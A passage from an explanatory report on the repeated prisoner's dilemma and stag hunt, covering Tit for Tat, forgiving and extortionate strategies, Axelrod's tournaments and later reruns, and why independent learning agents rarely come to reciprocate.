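Suppose the players choose only between Tit for Tat and permanent defection, and w = 0.9. Two Tit for Tat players earn 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 each, and two permanent defectors earn 10 each. When the two strategies meet, the defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + 9 = 14. The Tit for Tat player earns 0 in the first round and the same 9 from the later rounds.

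| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, w = 0.9 | Partner plays Tit for Tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Tit for Tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Agent always defects** | 14 | 10 |

The ranking is 30 > 14 > 10 > 9, which is the ranking R > T ≥ P > S of a stag hunt. Tit for Tat takes the place of hunting stag and permanent defection the place of hunting hare. The formula for the critical belief gives

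p* = (10 − 9) / ((30 − 14) + (10 − 9)) = 1/17.

An agent does better on average with Tit for Tat if the chance that its partner also plays Tit for Tat is more than about 6%. For an independent learner choosing between the two strategies, the gradient is now 17q − 1, where q is the probability that the partner plays Tit for Tat. In the one-round dilemma it was −1 − q.

| Probability of another round (w) | Average number of rounds | p* |
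|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1/7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1/17 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1/197 |

The threshold falls quickly because the gain from meeting another Tit for Tat player grows with every extra round, while the loss from meeting a permanent defector stays at P − S = 1, all of it in the first round. Above w = 0.6, Tit for Tat is also the risk-dominant choice of the two, so the forces that favoured hare in the last section's examples now favour cooperation.

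Repetition turns an incentive problem into a trust problem. The payoffs for whole strategies already reward cooperation between reciprocators, so players only need enough confidence that their partner is one. They must believe that the partner will answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A reputation for cooperating no matter what invites exploitation, because permanent defection against such a partner earns 50 at w = 0.9, while Tit for Tat earns 30.

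Repetition also makes cooperation easier in the stag hunt, where trust is the problem even in a single round. With the running stag hunt payoffs and w = 0.9, two Tit for Tat players earn 40 each and two permanent hare hunters earn 20 each. When a Tit for Tat player meets a permanent hare hunter, the hare hunter earns 21 and the Tit for Tat player 18. The critical belief falls from 2/3 to 2/21, because a player can try the stag once and return to hare if the partner hunts hare.

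However, the two-strategy table makes cooperation look easier for real learners than it is. A learning agent with memory has to learn a separate probability of cooperating for each history it can remember, rather than starting with Tit for Tat as an option. Early in training, its partner's moves hardly depend on its own, and against such a partner defection gives a higher payoff in every round. Both agents can therefore learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate.

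### How a few reciprocators can get started

Even at a threshold of 1/17, a single Tit for Tat player in a large population of permanent defectors earns only 9 from each partner, while the defectors earn 10 from each other. In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued that Tit for Tat can still invade if its players arrive in a cluster and meet each other more often than they would by chance.

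Let a Tit for Tat player have a share x of its meetings with others from the cluster and the rest with defectors. Its average total is 30x + 9(1 − x). The cluster is tiny compared with the population, so the defectors almost never meet its members and go on earning 10. Tit for Tat does better when

9 + 21x > 10, or x > 1/21.

Fewer than one meeting in twenty has to be with a fellow reciprocator. This threshold is slightly lower than 1/17 because the defectors outside the cluster rarely meet a Tit for Tat player, from whom they would earn 14. Retaliation also matters, because players who always cooperate would earn 0 from each defector and would need more than a third of their meetings to be with each other.

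Clustering does not help permanent defectors invade a population of Tit for Tat players. A defector earns 14 in a game against a Tit for Tat player and 10 against another defector, so clustering lowers its average score. Both scores are below the 30 that Tit for Tat players earn from each other.

The argument needs something that brings similar players together, such as kinship (as in Hamilton's biological examples) or living close to each other. In the earlier circle of hunters, contact between neighbours spread hare rather than stag because p* was 2/3. Here p* is 1/17, so one reciprocating neighbour out of two is more than enough to make Tit for Tat worthwhile.

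A population of Tit for Tat players can still become vulnerable to defection. Unconditional cooperators also earn 30 in this population, so they can become more common by chance. A defector earns 50 from each unconditional cooperator, so defection can return if there are enough of them.

### What mistakes do to Tit for Tat

Now suppose that each player occasionally makes a move it didn't intend. If two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, just as the first returns to cooperation. They then take turns defecting, each copying the other's last move, until another mistake happens. That mistake is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to leave both players defecting. If both are defecting, the next mistake starts the alternation again.

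In a long enough game the players spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each of the four payoffs then comes up equally often, and the average is

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25,

compared with 3 without mistakes. Two players who tossed coins would do just as well. Making mistakes rarer does not change this long-run average, because the pair also waits longer for the mistake that would put things right. It does delay the damage. If each player errs once in a hundred moves, about fifty rounds pass on average before the first mistake, so a game of ten rounds usually ends before anything goes wrong.

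### Forgiving some defections

One remedy is to let some defections go unpunished. Generous Tit for Tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after the partner defects. If g is too high, the partner does better by defecting, so the best value of g is the highest one that still deters defection.

In a game that is almost certain to continue, a player who defects once against Generous Tit for Tat and then cooperates gains T − R = 2 immediately. In the next round the partner retaliates with probability 1 − g, which gives the player S instead of R, a loss of 3. The player gains nothing overall from defecting if 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1/3. Permanent defection would earn an average of 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g per round, which is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as g is at most 1/2, so the stricter limit of 1/3 applies. In shorter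 games the partner is less likely to get the chance to retaliate, and at w = 0.9 the limit falls to about 0.26.

With g = 1/3, a mistake affects three rounds on average, including the one in which it happens. Two players who each err once in a hundred moves average about 2.97 a round in a long game, much closer to 3 than to 2.25.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that this kind of generosity can take over in simulated populations where strategies respond only to the partner's last move. According to an account of their work in the magazine Discover, nice players can't succeed without harsher ones, who later disappear. Sigmund warned in the same article against thinking of generous cooperation as the usual result.

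Harsher players have to come first because their critical belief, p*, is lower. At w = 0.9, a generous player that forgives a quarter of defections earns only 6.75 against a permanent defector, who earns 23. This raises p* from 1/17 for Tit for Tat to about 32% for the generous player. Tit for Tat can therefore spread from a much smaller share of the population, and generosity is an advantage only after defectors have become rare enough that most defections are mistakes.

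### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, is another simple strategy that corrects mistakes, but it does not forgive defections at random. It repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and switches after P or S, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. If two players using it are cooperating and one defects by mistake, that player gets T and defects again, while the other gets S and switches to defection. Both then get P, so they switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

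Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, simulated populations of probabilistic strategies with mutation and selection, and found that Pavlov did unexpectedly well. Its advantage over Generous Tit for Tat comes from how it treats unconditional cooperators. After defecting against one by accident, Pavlov gets 5 and keeps defecting, so such cooperators cannot become common by chance in a Pavlov population and allow defectors to invade. Pavlov players do not lose less from mistakes, at least with the payoffs used here. Each mistake between two of them lowers the pair's total payoff by 5 points, because it includes a round of mutual defection, compared with about 3 points for two generous players.

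Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) is weak against permanent defection. After both players defect, it tries cooperation again, so a permanent defector alternates between T and P. In the running example, the defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 per round, the same as under mutual cooperation. But the defector gets the 5 first, so defection does slightly better in any game that might end. At w = 0.9, it earns about 31, while cooperation earns 30. Pavlov is therefore not an equilibrium in the running example, though Tit for Tat is. A version that cooperates with probability slightly below 1 after mutual defection can be an equilibrium in a long game.

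How serious the weakness is depends on the payoffs. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, study the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that the partner gains b. If b is more than twice c, win-stay, lose-shift is a strict equilibrium in this game, meaning that a player who departs from it does worse. The timing of moves also matters. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* found that when players take turns instead of moving simultaneously and sometimes make mistakes, every stable cooperative strategy with one round of memory has to randomise after mutual defection, and none can fully resist invasion. As a result, cooperation tends to be less common when players alternate.

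### Strategies that fix the terms of the exchange

Tit for Tat can never earn more than its partner, as Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out. It was natural to assume that any simple strategy that rewards cooperation would have to be about as fair. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that this is false. By choosing the right four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round, a player can impose a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs in a long game:

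x × (own average) + y × (partner's average) + z = 0.

Nothing the partner does can break this relation. Press and Dyson call these zero-determinant strategies, after the algebra in their proof. Hilbe and colleagues give a more elementary proof, which runs as follows.

1. Treat the player's last move as a probability of cooperating, 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. The next probability differs from this by some amount.
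2. Set the four probabilities so that this change always equals x times the player's last payoff, plus y times the partner's, plus z.
3. Add up the expected changes over a long game. The total cannot exceed 1 in either direction, because a probability stays between 0 and 1. The average change per round therefore approaches zero.
4. That average is also x times the player's average payoff, plus y times the partner's, plus z. So this sum must be zero.

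Some choices of x, y and z would require probabilities below 0 or above 1, so not every relation is possible. A player can, for example, set its partner's score anywhere from P to R, but it cannot set its own score in the same way. A player that cooperates with probability 3/4 after mutual cooperation, 1/4 after cooperating alone, 1/2 after defecting alone and 1/4 after mutual defection holds its partner to an average of exactly 2. An independent learner facing this player would have nothing to learn, because no change in its behaviour could change its long-run reward.

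### Extortion

A player can also claim a larger share of the gains. Each player can guarantee at least P = 1 by defecting, so anything above 1 is a surplus. An extortionate strategy makes the player's own surplus a fixed multiple of the partner's. Press and Dyson work out a strategy with a multiple of 3 for the payoffs in the running example. After each round, the change in its probability of cooperating is its own surplus from that round minus three times the partner's, all divided by 26.

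| Last round | Own surplus | Partner's surplus | Own minus 3 × partner's | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the partner always defects, both players average 1. If the partner always cooperates, the partner averages about 1.91 and the extortioner about 3.73, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Full cooperation is the partner's best reply, because the partner can raise its own surplus only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. A higher multiple earns the extortioner more, up to a limit of 13/3, but shrinks the partner's reward for cooperating towards zero. With a multiple of 1, the same formula includes Tit for Tat, which makes the two players' averages equal.

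Press and Dyson tested this on a partner that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its own score, much like the gradient learners in the first section. The extortioner used a multiple of 5 and never changed its strategy. The partner learned to cooperate fully in all ten runs, which differed in how easily it could change each part of its strategy. The extortioner then scored about 3.94 and the partner about 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that this must always happen. They did show that a longer memory does not help the partner, because for any strategy that uses a long history, some strategy with the extortioner's shorter memory would give the extortioner the same score.

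A partner that recognizes the extortion can instead defect. It then gives up a surplus of 0.91 but reduces the extortioner's payoff by 2.73, which may persuade the extortioner to offer better terms. If the extortioner cannot or will not change its strategy, the partner loses its surplus and gains nothing.

Extortion depends on the temptation to defect, so it has little point in a stag hunt. With the stag hunt payoffs used in this report, a player could still keep its surplus over the mutual-hare payoff of 2 at three times its partner's surplus. Against a partner who always hunts stag, the extortionate player would average about 3.64, but it could get 4 by always hunting stag too.

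### Why extortion does badly in evolving populations

An extortioner does well against a partner that gives in, but two extortioners hold each other to a surplus of zero. Hilbe and colleagues point out that this limits extortion in a population where successful strategies spread, because extortioners meet each other more often as they become more common. Tit for Tat players also earn no surplus from extortioners, but they earn the full reward for cooperation when they meet each other.

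Extortion can still help cooperation to begin. In simulations with only permanent defection and win-stay, lose-shift, Hilbe and colleagues found that populations could stay stuck in defection for a long time. Extortioners earn the same as permanent defectors when the two meet, so their numbers can rise by chance. If the population is large enough, win-stay, lose-shift can take over once extortioners have replaced most of the defectors. Tit for Tat can play the same role as extortion. When the simulated players could use any strategy with one round of memory, evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations (about ten or fewer with the values Hilbe and colleagues used), where earning more than a rival matters more than earning a high payoff.

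This result changes when the players come from two separate populations, because extortioners in the same population then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts living in them, with the symbionts evolving faster. The symbionts gained at first by adapting to their hosts, but the hosts eventually evolved extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. The slower side therefore ended up with the larger share, which is relevant to learning agents that train at different speeds.

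Generosity does much better than extortion within a single population. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied strategies that measure both players' payoffs against R instead of P. When the average payoff falls below that of mutual cooperation, the generous player takes the larger share of the shortfall. With the payoffs used throughout this report, a generous player can make its own shortfall twice its partner's. Against a permanent defector, it then averages about 0.78 and the defector about 1.89. Although the defector scores more than the generous player, it would have earned 3 by cooperating, so a partner that wants to maximise its own payoff still learns to cooperate.

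Stewart and Plotkin simulated a thousand populations of 100 players in a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Each population began with an extortionate strategy, and on average the populations moved to generosity. A generous strategy of this type can resist every possible rival in a large population only if its own loss is at most about twice its partner's, assuming that differences in payoff have only a weak effect on which strategies spread. When the simulated populations could use any strategy with one round of memory, they spent more than a hundred times longer near the resistant generous strategies than expected by chance.

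Hilbe and colleagues attribute the decline of zero-determinant strategies in larger populations partly to win-stay, lose-shift. Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that can replace win-stay, lose-shift. The two groups differ on which cooperative strategy does best, but they agree that extortion does not last in a large, mixed population.

But the strategies that succeed in an evolving population are a poor guide to what works between two particular players. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. When the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer, extortion earned the program more than generosity did, and more than half of the extortionate programs earned more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. Once people had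 time to learn, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. This fits Press and Dyson's argument that refusing to cooperate with an extortioner makes sense only if the extortioner might give in.

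## Axelrod's tournaments and what later reruns changed

The best reply to one strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be a poor reply to another, and a player seldom knows which strategy it is facing. Robert Axelrod studied this problem by running a computer tournament, which he describes in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Most entrants were experts in game theory. Each submitted a program that chose whether to cooperate or defect in every round and could use the history of the match so far.

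### The first tournament

Fourteen people or teams sent in programs, and Axelrod added one called Random, which cooperated half the time. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself. Each match lasted 200 rounds and used the payoffs from this report's running prisoner's dilemma example. Axelrod ranked programs by their average points per match, so outscoring a partner earned no extra credit. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

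Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and came first with an average score of 504. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, found that being "nice" separated the strong entries from the weak ones. A nice program never defected first, or at least not until the last few rounds. The top eight entries were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504, while the best of the other programs averaged 401. Nice programs scored about 600 against each other, and there were enough of them to raise each other's averages.

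Tit for Tat won the tournament without outscoring any partner in a match. It defects only in the round after its partner does, so over a match it defects either as often as the partner or once less. If the partner defects in the last round, Tit for Tat cannot reply and finishes 5 points behind. Otherwise the match is a tie. Joss, a copy of Tit for Tat that also defected at random after a tenth of its partner's cooperative moves, beat Tit for Tat 241 to 236 but came twelfth in the tournament. In their match, two of Joss's unprovoked defections set off retaliation that left both programs defecting from round 26 to the end.

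The ranking among the nice programs depended on their scores against the other programs, above all one called Downing. Downing defected in its first two rounds and then tracked how its partner responded. Tit for Tat's prompt retaliation led Downing to cooperate, while most of the nice programs ended up in long stretches of defection with it. Rapoport and colleagues reprint the full table of scores, so readers can calculate the averages without the Downing match.

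| Program | Score against Downing | Average over all matches | Average without Downing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 597 | 504 | 498 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 601 | 500 | 493 |
| Nydegger | 158 | 486 | 509 |

Nydegger would have won if Downing had not been in the tournament, and Axelrod called Downing a kingmaker. He also found programs that would have beaten Tit for Tat in the same field. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program, but nobody submitted it. He concluded that the experts who entered had been too competitive and too slow to forgive.

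### The second tournament

Axelrod then sent this analysis to new entrants and ran the contest again. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes 62 entries, all from people with access to the first round's results, plus Random, for a total of 63 programs. The entrants came from six countries and included a ten-year-old hobbyist and the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith.

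The entrants no longer knew how long a match would last. The rules gave each round a 0.346% chance of being the last (w = 0.99654). Knight and colleagues explain that, in practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance and used the same five for every pair. He reported only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds), but the reported average of 151 implies that the fifth was 156.

Anyone could submit Tit for Tat to Axelrod's second tournament, but only Anatol Rapoport did, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, meaning they were never the first to defect, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen.

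Forgiveness earned fewer points in the second tournament than it would have in the first, because some entrants had written programs to exploit it. One of these, Tester, defected in the first round to see whether its partner would retaliate. If the partner did, Tester cooperated once to make peace and then played Tit for Tat. If not, it soon began to defect in every other round. Maynard Smith had entered Tit for Two Tats, which never retaliates against such a pattern. While Tester was alternating, it averaged 4 points a round and Tit for Two Tats averaged 1.5. Tit for Tat retaliated in the second round, and Tester cooperated with it from the third round on. Tit for Two Tats came 24th. Tester came only 46th, because it lost too many points by probing programs that retaliated.

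### Five properties of good play

Knight and colleagues summarise the advice Axelrod drew from the two tournaments as five properties. A good program is nice, provocable (it answers a defection promptly), forgiving (it returns to cooperation afterwards), non-envious (it does not try to do better than its partner) and simple enough for its partner to understand.

The evidence for these properties was uneven from the start. In the second tournament, niceness correlated with a program's score at 0.58, and the poor result of Tit for Two Tats shows why a program had to be provocable. The evidence for simplicity was much weaker. Tit for Tat was the shortest program in both tournaments, but Axelrod found that short programs did no better on average than long ones. A program also benefits from being easy to understand only if its partner tries to understand it, and few of the entries did.

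### The ecological simulation

A program might do well only because the field contained weak opponents. To test for this, Axelrod simulated a long series of further tournaments in which successful programs became more common. He made each program's share of the next generation proportional to its current share times its average score, with the average weighted by how common each opponent was. No new programs could appear, so he called the simulation ecological rather than evolutionary.

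A small example shows how this affects programs that exploit others. Suppose Tit for Tat, permanent defection and unconditional cooperation each start with a third of the population, and w = 0.9. Permanent defection scores best at first, about 24.7 against 23 for Tit for Tat, because it earns 50 from every unconditional cooperator. Its share rises to 41% by the fourth generation. By then unconditional cooperators have fallen to 20%, so defectors mostly meet each other and Tit for Tat. The defectors' share shrinks from then on.

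Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, rose and fell in the same way. Its share grew for about 200 generations, until the programs it exploited began to die out, and it was extinct by generation 1,000. Tit for Tat led throughout and was still growing faster than any other program at the end.

Axelrod also rescored the second tournament in six ways, each giving more weight to a different kind of opponent. Tit for Tat won five of the six and came second in the other. This makes it less likely that its original win was luck, though all six rescorings reused the same 63 programs.

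### Rerunning the original code

The programs from the first tournament are lost. Those from the second survive in the programming language Fortran, and Knight and colleagues made them run on modern machines without rewriting their decision rules. Many of the programs make random choices, so the results can vary each time the tournament is run. Axelrod reported one run, while the 2025 study ran the tournament 25,000 times.

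Tit for Tat came first in about 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's program, known by its file name, k42r, came first in about 31%. Tit for Tat averaged 2.878 points a round and k42r averaged 2.861, a difference of under 3 points in a match of average length. Borufsen's program finished third in 1980, but with different random numbers it could well have won.

k42r plays much like Tit for Tat, with additions. It has ways to break out of mutual defection and out of alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often its partner has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the partner looks random or very uncooperative.

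Most other programs finished within three places of their original rank. The main exception near the top was Champion, named after its author, which fell from second to twelfth. From round 26 on, Champion forgives a defection if the partner has cooperated often enough in the match so far, so it keeps a count of the partner's cooperative moves. The surviving code never reset this count between matches. A count left over from earlier partners would make the current one look more cooperative than it was. Knight and colleagues corrected the error but could not determine whether it had affected the 1980 results.

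The programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average. Most entrants had read that nice, forgiving programs did well and had written theirs accordingly, so Tit for Tat's earlier victory had helped shape the field it competed against.

To test how a few more entrants would have changed the result, Knight and colleagues next added every possible set of one to four programs from a modern collection of 209, which made nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit for Tat won 85% of those with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. Even with four newcomers, however, 94% of the field was still Axelrod's, so these win rates support Tit for Tat less strongly than they seem to. Knight (2025), in the blog post *A new preprint*, concludes from the same numbers that the original field suited Tit for Tat unusually well and that it is a mistake to generalise from it.

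### Errors and a larger field

Tit for Tat lost its lead when the researchers changed the conditions further. In one version, they kept the 63 original programs but gave every move a 1% chance of being reversed. A match of average length then contains about three mistakes, and each can start the alternating retaliation described in the last section. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. In another version, they combined the original programs with the whole modern collection, making 272 programs in total.

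| Tournament | Tit for Tat | k42r | k65r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's result, 63 programs | 1st | 3rd | 47th |
| 63 programs, 1% error | 28th | top ten | 1st |
| 272 programs, no error | 57th | 16th | 28th |
| 272 programs, 1% error | 70th | 25th | 5th |
| 272 programs, 5% error | 69th | 21st | 18th |

The program that won when errors were added, k65r, had come 47th in 1980. It cooperated in 61% of its moves, a little less than the average for that tournament, while Tit for Tat cooperated in 70%. Knight and colleagues concede that the comparison is partly unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had known that moves could go wrong. But their result shows that Axelrod's ranking measured how well the programs suited a game without errors.

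The best of the original entries, k42r, placed 16th of the 272 programs. Eleven of the fifteen programs above it were produced by automated training. The winner averaged 2.802 points a round and k42r 2.735, a small gap that amounts to about 10 points in a match of average length.

A smaller change to the field had less effect. When the researchers added only the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament, which included several zero-determinant strategies, Tit for Tat came fourth. A generous zero-determinant strategy won, followed by k42r and Generous Tit for Tat.

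### How automated search found better programs

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe how they trained these programs. The best one, in their own tournament and in the later field of 272, is a table. It looks up the partner's first two moves, the partner's last two moves and its own last two moves, and finds the move to make next. Six moves with two options each give 64 possible histories, and there are more than 10¹⁹ ways to fill in 64 entries, so nobody could try them all. The researchers used an evolutionary search instead:

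1. Start with 40 candidate programs.
2. Play each one many times against a fixed pool of opponents and record its average score.
3. Keep the ten best.
4. Make new candidates by combining the survivors and changing some of their entries at random.
5. Repeat this for 500 generations.

Other programs used small neural networks, or machines that switch between a few internal states. The researchers used a particle swarm for tables that hold probabilities instead of definite moves. In this method, many candidate settings move step by step towards the best ones found so far. The type of program seemed to matter little as long as there were no errors.

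In a tournament of 176 programs, repeated 50,000 times, the top eleven were all trained. Tit for Tat never came first. The best programs never defected first, and they cooperated fully with other strong programs. They gained their lead against weak opponents, as a simple trained program illustrates. It remembers only the last round and cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round | Tit for Tat | Trained program |
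|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 |
| Only the partner defected | 0 | 0.52 |
| Only the program itself defected | 1 | 0 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0.12 |

The trained program forgives about half of all defections against it, so it tends to restore cooperation sooner than Tit for Tat. But once it has defected against a cooperating partner, it keeps defecting until the partner retaliates. This earns it an average of about 2.70 points a round against a partner that plays randomly. Tit for Tat earns 2.25 because it keeps returning to cooperation with a partner that will never reciprocate.

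The trained programs had an advantage that Axelrod's entrants lacked, because Harper and colleagues trained them on much the same opponents that they later faced. The researchers also say that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. Even in the field of 272, most opponents came from the modern collection. The results therefore show that search can fit a program to a known field better than people usually can, but they are weaker evidence that these programs would do well against unfamiliar opponents.

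The trained programs had a smaller advantage when 5% of moves went wrong. The usual winner was then DBS, a program people had designed to tell a partner's accidental defections from deliberate ones. The two trained programs that ranked highest after it had both been trained in games with errors.

### The revised advice

Knight and colleagues replace Axelrod's five properties with five others, which three of them had worked out in earlier research:

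- Be a little envious.
- Be nice if there are no errors or the match is long.
- Reciprocate both cooperation and defection, retaliating readily in short matches and forgiving more when there are errors.
- It is acceptable to be clever.
- Adapt to how cooperative the field is.

"A little envious" means being willing to outscore a partner that allows it, as the trained program above does, but it does not mean trying to win every match. In the tournament of 176 programs, the best one outscored 48 of its 175 opponents in individual matches. Permanent defection outscored about 162 but did not finish in the top fifteen overall.

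### The objection that the rules chose the winner

Ten years before the reproduction, Amnon Rapoport and colleagues had argued that Tit for Tat's success depended on three choices that Axelrod never justified: the tournament format, the measure of success and the payoffs. (Amnon Rapoport is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.) They tested the first two choices using the scores from Axelrod's first tournament.

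To test the format, they divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42% of cases, but won only 11% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and the program that originally came sixth won 25%.

These two programs each beat Tit for Tat by 600 to 595, exactly the scores that result if both players in a match cooperate for 198 rounds and one then defects in the last two. The finalists were nearly always nice programs, which otherwise tie at 600, so a few points from the last two rounds could settle a final. This was possible only because everyone knew that a match had 200 rounds. Axelrod removed that knowledge in the second tournament, so the format result is weaker evidence about Tit for Tat than the percentages suggest.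 Winning a group still depended heavily on which weak programs happened to be in it, and the effect of removing Downing supports that part of the objection.

The second choice was to rank programs by points rather than by matches won. Tit for Tat cannot win a match, so it would have come last in a ranking by wins. Rapoport and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two rankings in the first tournament, and a negative one (−0.45) in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs. They compare Axelrod's rule to ranking football teams by goals scored. But goals matter in football only because they help to win matches, whereas the players in a prisoner's dilemma are assumed to want the points themselves. A ranking by wins also favours permanent defection, which no partner can outscore, even though two permanent defectors earn a third of what two cooperators do. Axelrod's measure is better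 for studying how to do well in a mixed-motive game. Counting wins would suit players who care only about staying ahead of a rival, but their game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

The payoffs are the most serious of the three. Rapoport and colleagues suggest T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200, which is still a prisoner's dilemma, and guess that Tit for Tat might not win with these numbers. In Axelrod's game, Tit for Tat could fall behind by at most 5 points in a match, while steady cooperation earned 600. With the new payoffs it could fall behind by 400, while 200 rounds of cooperation earn only 200. Under the conditions from the last section, Tit for Tat is now a best reply to itself only if the game lasts at least about a hundred rounds on average, compared with three under Axelrod's payoffs. The guess remains untested, but Rapoport and colleagues cite simulations by Tobias Kretz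 in which different payoffs produced different winners.

In a stag hunt, the programs that made Axelrod's rankings interesting would have had little to gain from unprovoked defection. Defecting against a cooperator earns 3 in the running example, while cooperating earns 4, so a program like Tester would lose a point each time it probed a cooperator. Mistakes, however, would do more harm than in the prisoner's dilemma. There, two Tit for Tat players caught in alternating retaliation average 2.5 a round, well above the 1 from mutual defection. In the stag hunt they average 1.5, less than the 2 they could each get by hunting hare.

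### How much of Axelrod's claim survives

Axelrod wrote that no strategy is best in every environment, and claimed only that Tit for Tat does well in a wide range of them. Later results count against even this claim. Tit for Tat came 57th of 272 programs, and 28th of 63 when one move in a hundred went wrong, which is respectable but not outstanding. The popular view that Tit for Tat is the right way to handle any conflict of this kind is unsupported.

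Axelrod's advice has held up better than tit for tat, the program that won his tournaments. Niceness, meaning never defecting first, still works under nearly every change of rules as long as moves are free of errors. Nice programs won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments, and the search by Harper and colleagues arrived at nice programs even though it rewarded only points. Retaliation and forgiveness still work too, but the best amount of each depends on the error rate and the opponents. The advice to keep programs simple has not held up. The advice against envy needs a qualification, since exploiting programs that never retaliate raised scores in the larger field. Axelrod's ecological simulation suggests that this advantage would shrink if unsuccessful programs dropped out, but neither later study reran the simulation with the trained programs in it.

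### What fixed programs leave out about learning

Downing was the closest to a learning agent in the first tournament. It estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate after Downing cooperated and after Downing defected, updating both estimates as it played, and chose whatever would earn the most in the long run if they were right. Both estimates started at one half. Cooperating isn't worthwhile with a partner that is equally likely to cooperate either way, so Downing defected in the first two rounds. Many partners retaliated, and it finished tenth. Axelrod calculated that Downing would have won by a large margin if it had started by assuming that its partner would respond to cooperation.

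Two entrants submitted this optimistic version to the second tournament, and both programs finished in the bottom half. Tester cooperated with them just over half the time, and they calculated that they should keep cooperating. Even for a program that learns within a match, the starting belief that works best against one set of opponents can work badly against another.

Downing lost what it had learned when the match ended, and its method of learning never changed. A trained agent carries its experience from match to match, and this changes the value of having a reciprocator as a partner. Consider an agent without memory that cooperates with probability p in every round of a long match against Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat copies it, and so also cooperates with probability p. In the running example the agent's average reward is

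3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²,

which rises at a rate of 3 − 2p. This is positive for every p, so an agent that adjusts p to raise its average over whole matches learns to cooperate fully. Against a partner whose behaviour does not depend on its own, the rate was −1 − q and the agent learned to defect. A tournament gives Tit for Tat almost no credit for this effect, because most of its partners would have played by the same rules whatever it taught them.

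The tournaments also relied on reciprocators that someone had already supplied. Anatol Rapoport wrote Tit for Tat by hand. Harper and colleagues used a search to find new programs, but the pool of opponents stayed fixed for 500 generations and contained many reciprocators to train against. If the opponents had been training at the same time, a program that scored well in one generation could have faced different partners in the next. When two independent learners start from scratch, each faces a partner that keeps changing and does not already reciprocate cooperation.

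## Learning that takes other learners into account

Two Tit for Tat players are in equilibrium if the repeated prisoner's dilemma is long enough, and in the running example they earn three times as much as two permanent defectors. Independent learners still usually end up always defecting, even when they can remember their partner's moves.

### Why independent learners rarely come to reciprocate

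Suppose a learner cooperates with a constant probability p in a long match of the running example. Its partner cooperates with probability a after the learner cooperates and with probability b after the learner defects. The learner's average reward then changes with p at the rate

rate = −1 + 4a − 5b − 2p(a − b).

As before, the rate is negative if the partner ignores the learner's moves (a = b) and positive if the partner plays Tit for Tat (a = 1 and b = 0). Between these extremes, the rate is positive only if the partner reciprocates quite strongly. If p is 1/2 and a and b are chosen at random, the rate is positive in only one case in six.

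The partner has no immediate reason to reciprocate that strongly. When p is 1/2, raising either a or b reduces the partner's reward at a rate of 0.75, because the partner cooperates more often while the learner's behaviour stays the same. A partner that is also an independent learner therefore lowers both probabilities. Reciprocity would increase the partner's reward only later, once the learner had learned to cooperate, and an independent learner's gradient does not include this later gain.

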